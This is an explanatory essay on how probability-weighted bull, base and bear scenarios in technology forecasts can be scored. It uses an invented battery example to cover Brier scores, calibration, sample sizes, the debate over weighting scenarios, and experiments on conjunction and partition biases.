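# The track record of probability-weighted scenarios in technology forecasts

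## What probability-weighted scenarios are and how they are scored

A probability-weighted scenario is a description of one possible future, with a probability assigned by its author. Strategy documents often contain three: a bull case, in which things go well; a base case, which the author treats as central; and a bear case, in which things go badly. The three probabilities, or scenario weights, add up to 100%. Financial firms use the format routinely. Morgan Stanley has required its stock analysts to publish bull, base and bear valuations since January 2007, according to the business school magazine INSEAD Knowledge. *Dot Dismissal*, from the investment manager PGIM, assigns a 40% probability to an "overheating" American economy, includes scenarios for recession, stagflation and a productivity boom, and averages expected returns across all four. Scenario planning is older than this practice,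 and planners still disagree about whether scenarios should have probabilities.

If scenario weights are accurate, bull cases given a 25% probability should happen about a quarter of the time. No published study appears to have tested this on a large set of weighted scenarios from technology strategy documents. The European Environment Agency's *Looking back on looking forward* (2009), a review by RAND researchers, gathered 52 works that evaluate scenarios. The reviewers sorted them into typologies, studies of which scenarios work where, studies of methods and institutions, studies of influence on decisions, and tests of strategies against several scenarios. They had no category for the accuracy of weights. They found little compelling evidence even that scenarios are useful, and identified only one empirical study that measured the effect on organisations' performance.

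The remaining evidence comes from substitutes, some closer than others to probability-weighted technology scenarios. Stock analysts' reports have the same three-case form, but research on them tends to score something other than the scenarios. For example, Hashim and Strong's *Do formal risk assessments improve analysts' target price accuracy?* measures the error of analysts' target prices, and only some of the reports it describes state probabilities. Companies' forecasts of their own projects and profits are made by people with money at stake, but they usually give a single figure or a range. Intelligence agencies produce many explicit probabilities, mostly about politics and war. Technology forecasts, including resolved forecasts about AI, cover the right subject but tend to concern a date or a yes-or-no event. Experiments can isolate how scenarios affect people's judgement, but they lose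 some realism.

### A 25/50/25 document

Take an invented document about a new type of battery. Its author projects annual sales in 2030 of 20 million units in the bear case, 50 million in the base case and 120 million in the bull case, with weights of 25%, 50% and 25%. To get the probability-weighted average, the author multiplies each figure by its weight and adds the results:

0.25 × 20 + 0.50 × 50 + 0.25 × 120 = 5 + 25 + 30 = 60 million.

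The average of 60 million is higher than the base case because the bull case is 70 million above the base case and the bear case is only 30 million below it. None of the three scenarios has sales of 60 million.

The average is also a poor check on the weights. Weights of 60% on the bear case, 0% on the base case and 40% on the bull case would give the same 60 million (12 + 48). So finding that a group's average forecasts are accurate doesn't test its weights.

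### What the 25% refers to

The 25% on the bull case could mean any of three things, and each calls for a different test.

A scenario's probability could be the chance that the outcome falls in a band. For example, a forecaster might give sales a 25% chance of ending below 35 million, a 50% chance of ending between 35 and 85 million, and a 25% chance of ending above 85 million. To test such probabilities, one can collect many forecasts of this kind and count how often the outcome landed in each band. The bands must not overlap, and together they must cover everything that can happen. This is harder to ensure with stories than with numerical ranges, because events may fit none of the three stories. A careful forecaster therefore adds a "none of these" category with its own probability. Such gaps occur in practice. The European Environment Agency review cites an examination of 20 scenario studies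 of American national security, all of which tended to extrapolate current concerns and rarely considered anything else.

Alternatively, a scenario's weight can be the probability that it will match the outcome more closely than the other scenarios do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports a survey, run from October 2025 to February 2026, that used this kind of weight. On average, economists gave a 47% chance that a "moderate" scenario would most closely match AI progress in 2030 and a 14% chance that a "rapid" one would, which leaves 39% for "slow". These weights need no "none of the above" category, because some scenario is always the closest. For example, a world with far less progress than the slow scenario describes would still count as slow.

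Someone has to judge which scenario fits best, using a rule fixed in advance. Suppose the base case is 50 million battery sales, the bull case is 120 million, and actual sales reach 80 million. The base case is closer by difference (30 million against 40 million), but the bull case is closer by ratio (1.5 against 1.6). AI scenarios are harder to judge because progress may be rapid in software and slow in robotics. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in the working paper of the same title behind the survey, warned respondents of this. Their own wording shows how easily two kinds of answer can be confused. They describe the answers as each person's probability that the world "will end up in" each scenario, but also say that they asked people to select the scenario that best represented their views. These are different questions, since someone who selects the moderate scenario might give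 it a probability of 40% or 90%.

The weight could also belong to a representative point. Decision analysts often simplify the arithmetic by replacing a full probability distribution with three values, commonly the P10, P50 and P90. These are the values that the outcome has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of falling below (some oil-industry texts reverse the labels). *Reexamining Discrete Approximations to Continuous Distributions* (Hammond and Bickel, 2013) describes a "25–50–25" shortcut, popular in oil and gas, that gives those points weights of 25%, 50% and 25%. The 25% is not the chance of any event. The P90 gets that weight even though the outcome exceeds it only 10% of the time. If the battery author used this method, sales should exceed 120 million one time in ten, and a checker who expected one in four would wrongly fault the forecast.

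One of the two checks that representative points need is whether the three points reproduce the mean and spread of the distribution they replace. Hammond and Bickel tested this on about 2,800 distribution shapes. The shortcut suits the symmetric bell curve, but its errors grow quickly as the distribution becomes lopsided. For one skewed shape in the middle of their range, its variance was off by about 25%, compared with about 10% for weights of 30%, 40% and 30% on the same points. The shortcut misleads in cases like the battery document, whose distribution has a long upper side.

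The other check, on the distribution itself, is whether a tenth of outcomes fall below the P10 and nine tenths below the P90 over many forecasts. Scoring how close the scenarios are to the outcome can also help. *From Samples to Scenarios* (2025) applies the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) to sets of weighted scenarios, so that sets with more weight near the outcome do better. In its standard form, the CRPS is the weighted average distance from the scenarios to the outcome, minus half the average distance between two scenarios drawn at random according to their weights. Lower scores are better. For the battery document, the score is 27.5 − 18.75 = 8.75 if sales reach 55 million, and 55 − 18.75 = 36.25 if they reach 110 million.

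### Calibration, discrimination and coverage

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If forty documents each give their base case a 50% probability and about twenty of those base cases occur, the weights are well calibrated at 50%.

Discrimination is how well a forecaster gives higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. Suppose 50 of 100 technologies will succeed. A forecaster who gives each a 50% chance is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination. A second forecaster gives 50 of them an 80% chance and the rest a 20% chance. If 40 of the first group and 10 of the second succeed, this forecaster has both calibration and discrimination. A third forecaster who uses the same two groups but gives them chances of 95% and 5% discriminates equally well but is poorly calibrated. This forecaster is overconfident, which means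 giving probabilities too close to 0 or 100%, or ranges too narrow, for the accuracy achieved.

Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, gives an early real example from weather forecasting, a table of 85 rain forecasts. It rained 7% of the time when the forecast probability was below 20%, and half the time when the forecast probability was 80% or more. The forecasters sensibly gave higher probabilities to the occasions when rain was more likely, but their probabilities were much too bold, and Brier advised adjusting the scale.

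A firm that gives its bull, base and bear cases weights of 25/50/25 in every document makes the same forecast each time, so its weights cannot show that a case is more likely in one document than in another. Readers can test only whether the three cases occur in those proportions overall.

Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside the stated range. A range from P10 to P90 should contain 80% of them. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) asked 24 language models to forecast quantities in a simulated strategy game, with ranges that should have contained 90% of the results. The ranges contained between 22% and 77%, depending on the model. At the longest horizon, the results exceeded the models' 75th percentiles 55.8% of the time, when the rate should have been at most 25%. The researchers note that low coverage can mean that a range is too narrow or that it is in the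 wrong place.

If scoring doesn't penalize wide ranges, forecasters can achieve high coverage by widening theirs. A range from a bear case of zero to a bull case of a billion batteries will contain any outcome. Hashim and Strong point out that a stock analyst whose target price missed can still argue that the real price fell between the bull and bear cases.

### The Brier score

The usual way to turn a forecast and an outcome into one number comes from the same 1950 paper. Brier worked at the US Weather Bureau and wanted a score that gave forecasters no reason to shade their reports. For each category, take the stated probability, subtract 1 if the category occurred and 0 if it did not, and square the result. The sum is the Brier score:

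B = (f₁ − o₁)² + (f₂ − o₂)² + … + (fᵣ − oᵣ)²

where each f is a stated probability and each o is 1 or 0. Zero is perfect. The worst possible score is 2, for complete certainty about something that did not happen. (Many later writers count only one side of a yes-or-no question, which halves the scale.) Brier's illustration was ten forecasts of rain or no rain that together scored 0.19. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so a forecaster with no skill who said 30% every time would have scored 0.42.

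Of the three imaginary technology forecasters, the one who says 50% throughout scores 0.50, the calibrated one who says 80% and 20% scores 0.32, and the overconfident one who says 95% and 5% scores 0.365. Lower scores are better, so the overconfident forecaster still benefits from separating likely events from unlikely ones, but loses part of that gain through overconfidence.

For the 25/50/25 document there are only two possible scores. If the base case happens:

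0.25² + (0.50 − 1)² + 0.25² = 0.0625 + 0.25 + 0.0625 = 0.375.

If the bull case happens, or equally the bear case:

(0.25 − 1)² + 0.50² + 0.25² = 0.5625 + 0.25 + 0.0625 = 0.875.

An author who knows nothing and gives each of the three cases a one-third chance always scores 0.667. If the true chances are 25/50/25, a document that uses those weights scores 0.375 half the time and 0.875 the other half, for an average of 0.625. The table adds two bolder sets of weights.

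| Weights (bear/base/bull) | Score if the base case happens | Score if a side case happens | Average score if the true chances are 25/50/25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25/50/25 | 0.375 | 0.875 | 0.625 |
| Equal thirds | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| 10/80/10 | 0.060 | 1.460 | 0.760 |
| 0/100/0 | 0 | 2 | 1.000 |

A forecaster who believes three scenarios have probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25% can expect the best score by reporting those numbers. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property proper, and *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of the field, gives the property as the reason such rules encourage honest reports. If those probabilities are right, a forecaster who reports 10%, 80% and 10% identifies the most likely scenario but scores worse on average than one who gives all three equal probability.

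### How many forecasts it takes

The top two rows of the table differ little. Being exactly right about 25/50/25 improves the expected score by only 0.042, from 0.667 to 0.625. Scores vary far more by luck. The two possible scores are equally likely and 0.5 apart, so the standard deviation is 0.25 per forecast, six times the gain.

Averaging over many forecasts reduces the effect of luck. The standard error of an average over n independent forecasts is 0.25/√n, and by a common rule of thumb, a result should be at least two standard errors from zero. Setting 2 × 0.25/√n equal to 0.0417 gives √n = 12, so n = 144.

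The 25/50/25 weights beat equal thirds only if the base case happens more than five times in twelve, or more than 60 times in 144 forecasts. If the weights are right, the expected number is 72, with a standard deviation of 6. Even 144 forecasts is a low requirement, because a perfectly correct set of weights would pass the test only about half the time at that size. Raising that chance to four in five would take roughly 290 forecasts.

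Sharper weights take fewer forecasts to confirm. If 10/80/10 were exactly right, its average score would be 0.34, and about 12 forecasts would be enough to confirm it. Moderate weights, which seem prudent in a strategy document, take the longest to confirm. Small weights are hard to test for a different reason, which is that the events they are assigned to seldom occur. Bradley, Schwartz and Hashino (2008), in *Sampling Uncertainty and Confidence Intervals for the Brier Score and Brier Skill Score*, found that for infrequent events it takes a few hundred forecasts with known outcomes to establish that a forecaster has any skill. Mason, writing on the verification of weather forecasts, notes that a good score is much easier to get by chance when there are only a handful of cases. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) recommends checking, before anyone looks at the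 observations, whether the expected amount of data would be enough to distinguish two forecasts.

A single document provides only one outcome to score, which is usually weak evidence about the quality of its weights. If the base case happens, the document's 50% weight compares with 33% under equal thirds, so the result favours the document's weights by odds of 1.5 to 1. If the bull case happens, the document's 25% weight means the result favours equal thirds by 4 to 3. Neither result should change a reader's view much. One outcome can discredit a document's weights only if they were extreme, such as 1% on something that then happens.

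History happens only once, so nobody can rerun the battery market to find the true probability of an event. Lee and colleagues could rerun their simulated worlds, and they restarted each one from the same moment up to 1,000 times with different random numbers. They treated the share of runs in which an event occurred as its true probability and scored a forecast by its squared distance from that share, which they call the excess Brier score. Luck has almost no effect on this score because the share comes from many runs. For example, a forecast of 25% for an event that occurs in 10% of the runs has an excess Brier score of 0.15², or 0.0225.

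### Remembered hits, vague wording and shared shocks

In practice, people rarely assemble 144 documents and instead rely on the few they remember. According to the European Environment Agency review, advocates of scenarios tend to rest their case on a handful of well-known corporate success stories. Such stories prove little without a count of the failures. If ten firms each publish a different, independent long shot at 10%, the chance that at least one comes true is 65%. The firm whose long shot comes true may be quoted for years, even though its forecast was no better than the other nine. The remedy is to choose the documents before the outcomes are known and then score all of them.

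It is often impossible to score every scenario because the text does not specify which outcomes would count. A bull case of "rapid adoption" with no quantity or date can fit almost any outcome, and even the people who wrote the scenarios may disagree about what they meant. The agency's review describes a project at the Netherlands Institute for Spatial Research in which observers found three contradictory interpretations of the axes that defined the scenarios. The project continued, and its publications treated the axes differently. A later scorer has to either drop such scenarios, which leaves a sample of unusually precise authors, or interpret them in hindsight, which lets knowledge of the outcome influence the score.

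Technology forecasts made at the same time are not independent, as the calculation above also assumed, because one recession, export ban or research breakthrough can push fifty documents into their bear or bull cases together. If the scores of any two forecasts have a correlation of ρ, then n forecasts carry as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, 144 forecasts are equivalent to about nine independent ones, and adding more forecasts with the same correlation could never raise that number above ten.

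Ortec Finance, a firm that sells simulated economic scenarios, compared its past scenario distributions with what followed. The match was good, but fewer outcomes than expected fell in the outer tails, which might mean that the ranges were too wide. The firm decided not to act on this because the test covered mostly years of expansion and rising markets, and the missing bad outcomes might not have happened yet. Settling the question would require forecasts from years with different shocks, not just more forecasts from the same years.

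## Arguments for and against putting probabilities on scenarios

Many scenario planners refuse to state the probabilities that scoring requires. Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, wrote scenarios in the 1950s to show the US Air Force several paths to nuclear war. He meant them as hypothetical and saw no need for probabilities. Millett (2009), in *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?*, recounts how two companies then took up the technique but handled probabilities differently. Ian Wilson's team at General Electric put intuitive probabilities on its four scenarios for the American consumer market, while Pierre Wack's team at the oil company Shell put none on its scenarios for international oil. Wilson later adopted Wack's approach, and planners from Shell and their associates taught it to much of the profession.

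### Shell's case against

Wack wanted to change how managers thought rather than tell them what to expect. Millett quotes a colleague who remembered Wack calling probability analysis "an enemy to thinking". *Scenarios, probability and possible futures* (Ha-Duong, 2006) reproduces more practical objections from Adam Kahane, also of Shell. Kahane said that Shell wanted several scenarios plausible enough that managers would dismiss none of them, that any one scenario had only an infinitesimal chance of being right, and that people tend to focus on numbers and miss the structural message. Other opponents add that a team can usually agree on a set of plausible stories but rarely on their probabilities.

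Shell's planners did judge how likely their scenarios were, however. *Scenarios* (Wack, 1985) describes the set they presented in 1972. In one family of scenarios, oil supply was disrupted around 1975, which the planners thought was the most likely outcome. They built a second family, in which supply was sufficient, largely to show managers how improbable the managers' assumptions were. One of these scenarios needed "three miracles": huge discoveries in every oil province, producing countries willing to deplete their reserves to suit their customers, and no emergency that called for spare capacity. Shell's exploration staff put the chance of finding enough oil at 30% in each province, and thought it very unlikely in all of them together. By 1973 the planners had dropped the second family.

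The oil embargo came that October, and the episode made scenario planning famous, but it is weaker evidence against weights than its fame suggests. Wack found that after the 1972 presentations, no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were acting on the scenarios, and he blamed the scenarios' design. Shell is only one company and never published weights, so its experience cannot show whether weights would have made managers more or less willing to act. A better test would give comparable planning teams the same scenarios, add weights for half of the teams, and compare the range of outcomes each team prepared for.

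The same trial could settle whether probabilities draw managers to the middle case. *Global-Change Scenarios*, a report from the US Climate Change Science Program, warns that people who receive a high, a low and a middle scenario may ignore the outer two and treat the middle one as a confident projection. To avoid this, many developers provide an even number of scenarios. The report gives no data on how often the problem occurs, and the problem it describes arises without any probabilities. Putting a 50% probability on the base case might make it worse by marking that case as the favourite, or might help by reminding managers that there is a 50% chance of something else happening.

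### The arithmetic of detail

Kahane's point about infinitesimal chances is mostly arithmetic. If a story needs five independent steps, each with an 80% chance, the chance that all five happen is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33.

A story with five independent steps, each 80% likely, has about a 33% chance of coming true. In a well-made story, however, the steps are seldom independent, because one helps to cause the next. If the first step has an 80% chance and each of the four later steps has a 95% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole story has a 65% chance. The same reasoning applies to Shell's 30% chance per province. Three independent provinces would all succeed 2.7% of the time, but if success in all three depended on the same geological conditions, the figure could be as high as 30%.

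Adding a requirement to a scenario can never make it more probable, whether or not its events are independent. Laboratory studies have found that readers often feel that it does. Scoblic and Tetlock (2020), in *A Better Crystal Ball*, give the example of someone who thinks a war with China over a clash in the Taiwan Strait is more likely than a war with China from any cause.

A broad class of futures avoids the problem because it includes many different stories. If a scenario with the same five independent steps counts as having happened when at least four of them occur, its probability rises to 74%. The research institute Battelle, where Millett worked, built this kind of grouping into its software. Its scenarios used as many as 24 factors, each with two to four possible states. Even two states each would give about 17 million combinations, so the software sorted them into clusters and assigned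 probabilities to the clusters. *Global-Change Scenarios* applies the same idea to written scenarios. A story with 4% economic growth can represent "high" growth generally, and its probability then applies to a "thick slice" of futures that resemble it more than they resemble the other stories in the set.

Critics reply that nobody can say where such a slice ends. Forecasters can check this before any outcome is known by giving several judges the scenarios and a list of invented futures, and asking which scenario each future belongs to. If the judges often disagree, the weights have no clear meaning. If many futures fit none of the scenarios, the set needs the "something else" scenario that Wheatcroft, Wynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Scenario Culture*, suggest for incomplete sets.

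### What readers do when the weights are missing

The best-known dispute over unweighted scenarios concerns climate change. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) published 40 scenarios of greenhouse gas emissions to 2100. The developers called the main ones "equally sound" but denied that this meant equally likely. Projections based on the scenarios put warming between 1990 and 2100 at 1.4 to 5.8 °C. The top of the previous range was 3.5 °C, and according to Ha-Duong, the increase was based on little new science. The 5.8 °C figure appears to come from combining the new high-emissions scenario with an unchanged high estimate of how strongly the climate responds.

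In *What is 'dangerous' climate change?*, the climate scientist Stephen Schneider (2001) argued that policy had to begin with an assessment of how likely dangerous warming was. Without one, he warned, users would pick scenarios arbitrarily or treat them all as equally probable. Two of the scenarios' developers, Grubler and Nakicenovic (2001), disagreed in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate*. They wanted research on all the potential outcomes rather than guesses about which was most likely, and argued that science could not determine probabilities for social and economic events so far ahead.

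Schneider's prediction about users was largely right. *Global-Change Scenarios* reports that many later researchers assumed the probabilities they needed, either by counting each scenario equally or by spreading probability evenly over the whole range. These shortcuts can give quite different answers. Suppose the battery document from the previous section had listed sales of 20, 50 and 120 million units without weights. A reader who picks the middle case would plan for 50 million. One who counts the scenarios equally would expect 63 million, and one who spreads probability evenly from 20 to 120 million would expect 70 million. The document's actual weights gave 60 million.

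Calling scenarios equal also implies a judgement about their probability. Wheatcroft and colleagues observe that when Britain's National Grid described its energy scenarios as "equally plausible", it arguably endorsed the view that none was more likely than another. Extreme scenarios are even easier to mistake for predictions. In 2003 consultants working for a Pentagon planning office described an abrupt climate change that would cool Europe by 6 °F and create 400 million migrants by 2020. They conceded that the scenario pushed the limits of plausibility, but a British newspaper then used it to attack American climate policy. In *The Rise of the Futurists*, Montgomery and Nelson (2020) see a similar problem in technology policy, where officials use fictional scenarios to make predictions about AI.

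Bad guesses by readers do not prove that experts would guess better, which was Grubler and Nakicenovic's main doubt. Only a record of expert probabilities over long horizons could settle the question. *Global-Change Scenarios* notes that forecasters routinely make probabilistic projections of population and economic growth, but do so poorly or not at all for technological innovation. It still prefers wide ranges to none, and finds the case for probabilities strongest when a scenario is mainly a projection of one quantity and weakest when it is a complex narrative. It also argues that weights are more valuable when readers are many and varied, since the authors cannot talk to each of them. By that reasoning, a published sales forecast should have weights, while a story that a management team writes for itself may not need them.

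Millett supports putting probabilities on scenarios when a team has the time and budget for them, understands them as judgements to revise as news arrives, and works for managers who value numbers. He argues that assigning probabilities makes people explain their assumptions and take seriously the likely scenarios they dislike. His conditions concern whether an organisation will accept probabilities, not whether its past probabilities were accurate. Battelle's software produced weighted scenarios in well over 100 projects for companies and governments. Scoring those projects would come close to providing the test that weighted scenarios lack, but Millett does not report a count of how they turned out.

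### Decisions that need only rough weights

Nobody can calculate an expected value without weights, but a decision may require much less than an exact number. Suppose the battery company must choose between two factories, with these profits in millions of dollars:

| | Bear case | Base case | Bull case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small factory | 10 | 30 | 30 |
| Large factory | −30 | 40 | 100 |

With weights of 25/50/25, the small factory earns 25 on average and the large one 37.5. If the base case keeps its 50%, the large factory has the higher average until the weight on the bear case passes about 36%. Two analysts who put the bear case at 15% and 30% can therefore both prefer the large factory.

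Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues (2004), in *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers*, propose a method that starts from the available policies. Analysts search a large set of computer-generated futures for those in which a policy does badly, then ask how probable those futures would have to be to justify choosing a different policy. Lempert and colleagues recommend this for "deep uncertainty", when people do not know or cannot agree on the right model, the probabilities or the values at stake. They think the usual approach of estimating probabilities first is probably more useful where the science is well understood or there are few ways to hedge.

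Some planners try to choose without any probabilities. National Grid has used "least worst regret", which compares each option with the best one available in each scenario and picks the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. The large factory's worst shortfall is 40, in the bear case, and the small factory's is 70, in the bull case, so the rule selects the large factory. If the planners leave out the bull case as too far-fetched, the small factory's worst shortfall drops to 10 and the rule selects it instead. Wheatcroft and colleagues object that deciding which scenarios to include is therefore an implicit judgement about probability.

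They also point out that some decision-makers can influence which scenario happens. If a large factory would itself make batteries cheap enough for the bull case, the author should give separate weights for building it and for not building it.

### Possibility levels

Ha-Duong proposes a compromise for experts who can tell how surprising a future would be but not how probable it is. The experts give each future a possibility level between 0 and 1, and its probability cannot exceed that level. If a horse's victory has a possibility of 0.3, its probability may be anything from 0 to 0.3. A level of 1 means that the future is entirely plausible, not that it is certain. At least one future must have that level, and several can. A detailed story can therefore have a possibility of 1 and a probability close to zero, which answers Kahane's objection.

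The possibility that one of two futures happens is the larger of their two levels:

Π(A or B) = max(Π(A), Π(B)).

In one of Ha-Duong's examples, three futures have possibility levels of 0.4, 1 and 0.2. The chance that either the first or the third happens is at most 0.4, so the second has a probability of at least 0.6. The first and third cannot be ranked by likelihood, because both probabilities might be zero.

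For a set of three scenarios, Ha-Duong recommends a level of 1 for the central one and about one third for each extreme. The extremes are then far apart, but he argues that all three scenarios could still be equally likely, so nobody can dismiss the extremes as less probable. His own rule for combining levels contradicts this. If the bull and bear cases each have a level of one third, the probability that either happens is also at most one third, so the base case must have a probability of at least two thirds. That excludes both equal thirds and 25/50/25. The recommendation works only if the reader treats each level as a separate ceiling on probability.

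A track record can show that ceilings are too low, for instance if events given a possibility of one third happen half the time. But an analyst who gives every event a possibility of 1 would never be proved wrong, so a scorer would also have to reward low ceilings. Ha-Duong concedes that expected values are hard to calculate from possibility levels. Companies often want weights for that calculation.

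### Three points in place of a distribution

When the three cases are representative points, a common alternative to 25/50/25 puts weights of 30%, 40% and 30% on the P10, P50 and P90. The 30% comes from the bell curve, whose P10 and P90 lie 1.28 standard deviations either side of the middle. If each outer point has weight w, the variance of the three points is 2w × 1.28² times the true variance, so the two variances match when w is about 0.30. Even on the bell curve, weights of 25/50/25 reproduce only 82% of the variance.

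The battery document's long upper side is a harder test. Suppose that sales follow a lognormal distribution, in which doubling the middle value is as likely as halving it, with a P50 of 50 million and a P90 of 120 million. The P10 is then 21 million, close to the document's 20 million. Applying both sets of weights to the document's figures gives:

| | Average (millions) | Standard deviation (millions) |
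|---|---|---|
| Full distribution | 63 | 49 |
| 30/40/30 | 62 | 40 |
| 25/50/25 | 60 | 37 |

Both shortcuts estimate the average well but the spread poorly. They also hide the tail. The full distribution gives sales a 5% chance of exceeding 150 million, which matters to anyone arranging lithium supplies, but the highest of the three points is 120 million.

A three-point approximation can misstate even the average when there are only two possible outcomes and they are far apart. Suppose a battery format has a 45% chance of becoming the standard and selling 110 million units, and otherwise sells 10 million. The true average is 55 million. But the P10 and P50 are both 10 million and the P90 is 110 million, so weights of 30/40/30 give 40 million. If the chance of success rises to 55%, the true average rises to 65 million, but the approximation jumps to 80 million. Forecasters can calculate these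 errors only when they know the distribution.

### Tying scenarios to questions that can be scored

Scoblic and Tetlock would keep the long-range scenarios but put probabilities on nearer events. Tetlock had recruited a team of volunteers for a forecasting tournament set up by a US intelligence research agency. He and Scoblic acknowledge that even the best forecasters do little better than guessing when they look three to five years ahead, so they propose clusters of short-range questions whose answers indicate which scenario is emerging. For a RAND scenario of a "triumphant" China in 2050, one of their questions was whether China's economy would grow by more than 10% in 2023. Each question must be clear enough that a clairvoyant could answer it without asking what it meant. RAND's forecasting group has since worked with the forecasting platform Metaculus on a five-step version, *Integrated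 strategic forecasting*, and applied it to a question about AI agents.

Forecasters can use the signposts to update a scenario's weight. Suppose a bull case starts at 25%, and an early sales target has a 60% chance of being met under the bull case and a 30% chance otherwise. Meeting the target raises the bull case to 40%, since 0.15/(0.15 + 0.225) = 0.4, and missing it lowers the bull case to 16%.

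Researchers can judge the forecasts of the target once they know whether it was met, but this will tell them little about the accuracy of the 60% and 30%. Those two figures are judgments, and they determine how far the weight moves. To test them, researchers would need many completed scenarios, with signposts chosen by people who did not know the outcomes.

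## Experiments on how scenarios affect probability judgements

Most scenario weights come from judgement, and psychologists have long studied how the wording of a question changes such judgements. People often judge a future more probable when it comes with a plausible cause, and more probable still when someone divides it into several cases. Other experiments have produced conflicting results on whether reading scenarios makes forecasters less sure of themselves, as planners hope.

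### Detailed stories

In July 1982 Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. Some estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Others estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would suspend relations. The combination cannot be likelier than the suspension alone, yet the average estimate was 0.47% for the combination and 0.14% for the suspension. (These are geometric means, which a few very high answers distort less.)

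Forecasters and students both gave detailed scenarios higher probabilities than the broader events that included them. Forecasters gave a 0.22% chance to a 30% fall in American oil consumption, and a 0.36% chance to the same fall with a dramatic rise in prices. Among 245 Canadian undergraduates, the estimate was 2.2% for a North American flood that drowned more than 1,000 people, and 3.1% for a flood that killed as many after a Californian earthquake.

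Each person in these studies saw only one version, so nobody contradicted themselves. The mention of Poland may have alerted people to a real danger that the others had overlooked, in which case 0.14% was the mistaken figure. The experiment cannot rule this out, but it shows that the two averages cannot both be right, and that the probability people assign to an event can depend on how detailed the scenario is.

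Many people make the error even when they see both versions. In the best-known example, Tversky and Kahneman described an outspoken woman named Linda, who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about social justice. They asked 142 undergraduates whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement, and 85% chose the feminist bank teller. Doctors made the same error when judging symptoms. When 103 hospital doctors ranked a patient's possible symptoms by likelihood, an average of 91% put an unlikely symptom combined with a typical one above the unlikely symptom alone.

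Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people judge how well a description fits their picture of a person or situation, or how strongly one event would cause another, and use that impression in place of a probability. In a test that isolated the causal link, 58% of 115 undergraduates thought that a randomly chosen man was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than just to have had a heart attack. When the question paired his heart attack with the age of a different man, the error rate fell to 29%. This is a problem for scenario writers, whose work is mostly linking events by cause and effect.

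Simple changes of wording can greatly reduce such errors. In a similar health survey, 65% of students who were asked for percentages gave a higher figure for men over 55 with heart attacks than for all men with heart attacks. The share was 25% when the question asked how many of 100 men fell into each group, and 11% when students also had to estimate first how many of the men were over 55. A battery company's planners could likewise imagine 100 launches and estimate how many would have sales above 85 million, and how many would have sales above 85 million after a fall in lithium prices.

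Rewording reduced errors less in the Linda problem, where 56% still chose the wrong option when asked which one they would bet on. Tversky and Kahneman designed their problems to provoke errors, so these percentages are not estimates of how often strategists make such errors.

### Dividing an event into cases

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. "Death from a traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident" covers exactly the same deaths as "accidental death", but the longer description tends to get a higher probability. In the theory, each description has a level of support, s, which reflects the strength of the evidence it brings to mind. The judged probability that A is true rather than B is

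P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

Listing the parts of A, which psychologists call unpacking, generally raises s(A) and therefore the judged probability of A. Unpacking B lowers it. Tversky and Koehler's experiments confirmed both predictions. They also found that people's probabilities for two complementary events add up to 100%, while their probabilities for three or more separate cases add up to more. The excess was greater when people judged probabilities than when they judged frequencies, which fits Tversky and Kahneman's finding that people's answers improved when the question was about 100 men.

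The battery document illustrates how the probabilities of scenarios could add up to more than 100%. Suppose the bear, base and bull cases have support of 25, 50 and 25 when the author thinks about each one specifically, but the alternatives to each case lose a fifth of their support when the author lumps them together as "anything else". The bear and bull cases then each get 25/(25 + 60), or 29%, and the base case gets 50/(50 + 40), or 56%, which makes a total of 114%.

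A published document would rarely show this, because its author adjusts the weights until they add up to 100%. The adjustment does little harm in this example because the author treated all three cases alike. Dividing each weight by 1.14 gives about 26%, 49% and 26%, close to the original 25%, 50% and 25%.

Probability-weighted scenarios work less well if the document describes one case in more detail than the others. *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* (Fox and Clemen, 2005) found that people's probabilities lean towards equal shares across whatever categories the question offers. Fox and Clemen call this partition dependence. Their explanation is that people start by giving every category the same probability, then adjust too little for what they know. The starting point is 33% each with three categories and 25% each with four.

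Fox and Rottenstreich had earlier found partition dependence in questions that never listed the categories. Asking whether Sunday will be hotter than any other day next week suggests two possibilities, so the starting probability is one half. Asking whether the hottest day of the week will be Sunday suggests seven, so it is one seventh. In four studies, people's answers leaned towards the probability the wording implied. A later replication, *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, also supported partition dependence but found it more sensitive to context than expected.

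Clemen and Ulu (2008), in *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*, describe such judgements as a mixture of the support for an event and a prior belief that all the events are equally likely. In a simple version with n categories, a person who gives a share w to the evidence would report

judged probability = w × (probability from the evidence) + (1 − w)/n.

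Suppose the battery author's evidence supports 25/50/25 and w is 0.7, a figure invented for this example. With three cases, the bear case gets 0.7 × 25% + 10% = 27.5%. If the author splits the bear case into "lithium stays expensive" and "a rival battery wins", there are four categories, and each gets a fixed 7.5%. The two bear categories together then get 0.7 × 25% + 2 × 7.5% = 32.5%.

| | Evidence alone | Three cases | Bear case divided in two |
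|---|---|---|---|
| Bear, total | 25% | 27.5% | 32.5% |
| Base | 50% | 45% | 42.5% |
| Bull | 25% | 27.5% | 25% |

The bear case has gained five percentage points without any new information about batteries. Dividing it into four would raise its total to 37.5%. With the sales figures from the original document, dividing it in two reduces expected sales from 61 million to about 58 million. The large factory in the previous section would still have the higher average profit, so that choice would not change, but a closer decision might.

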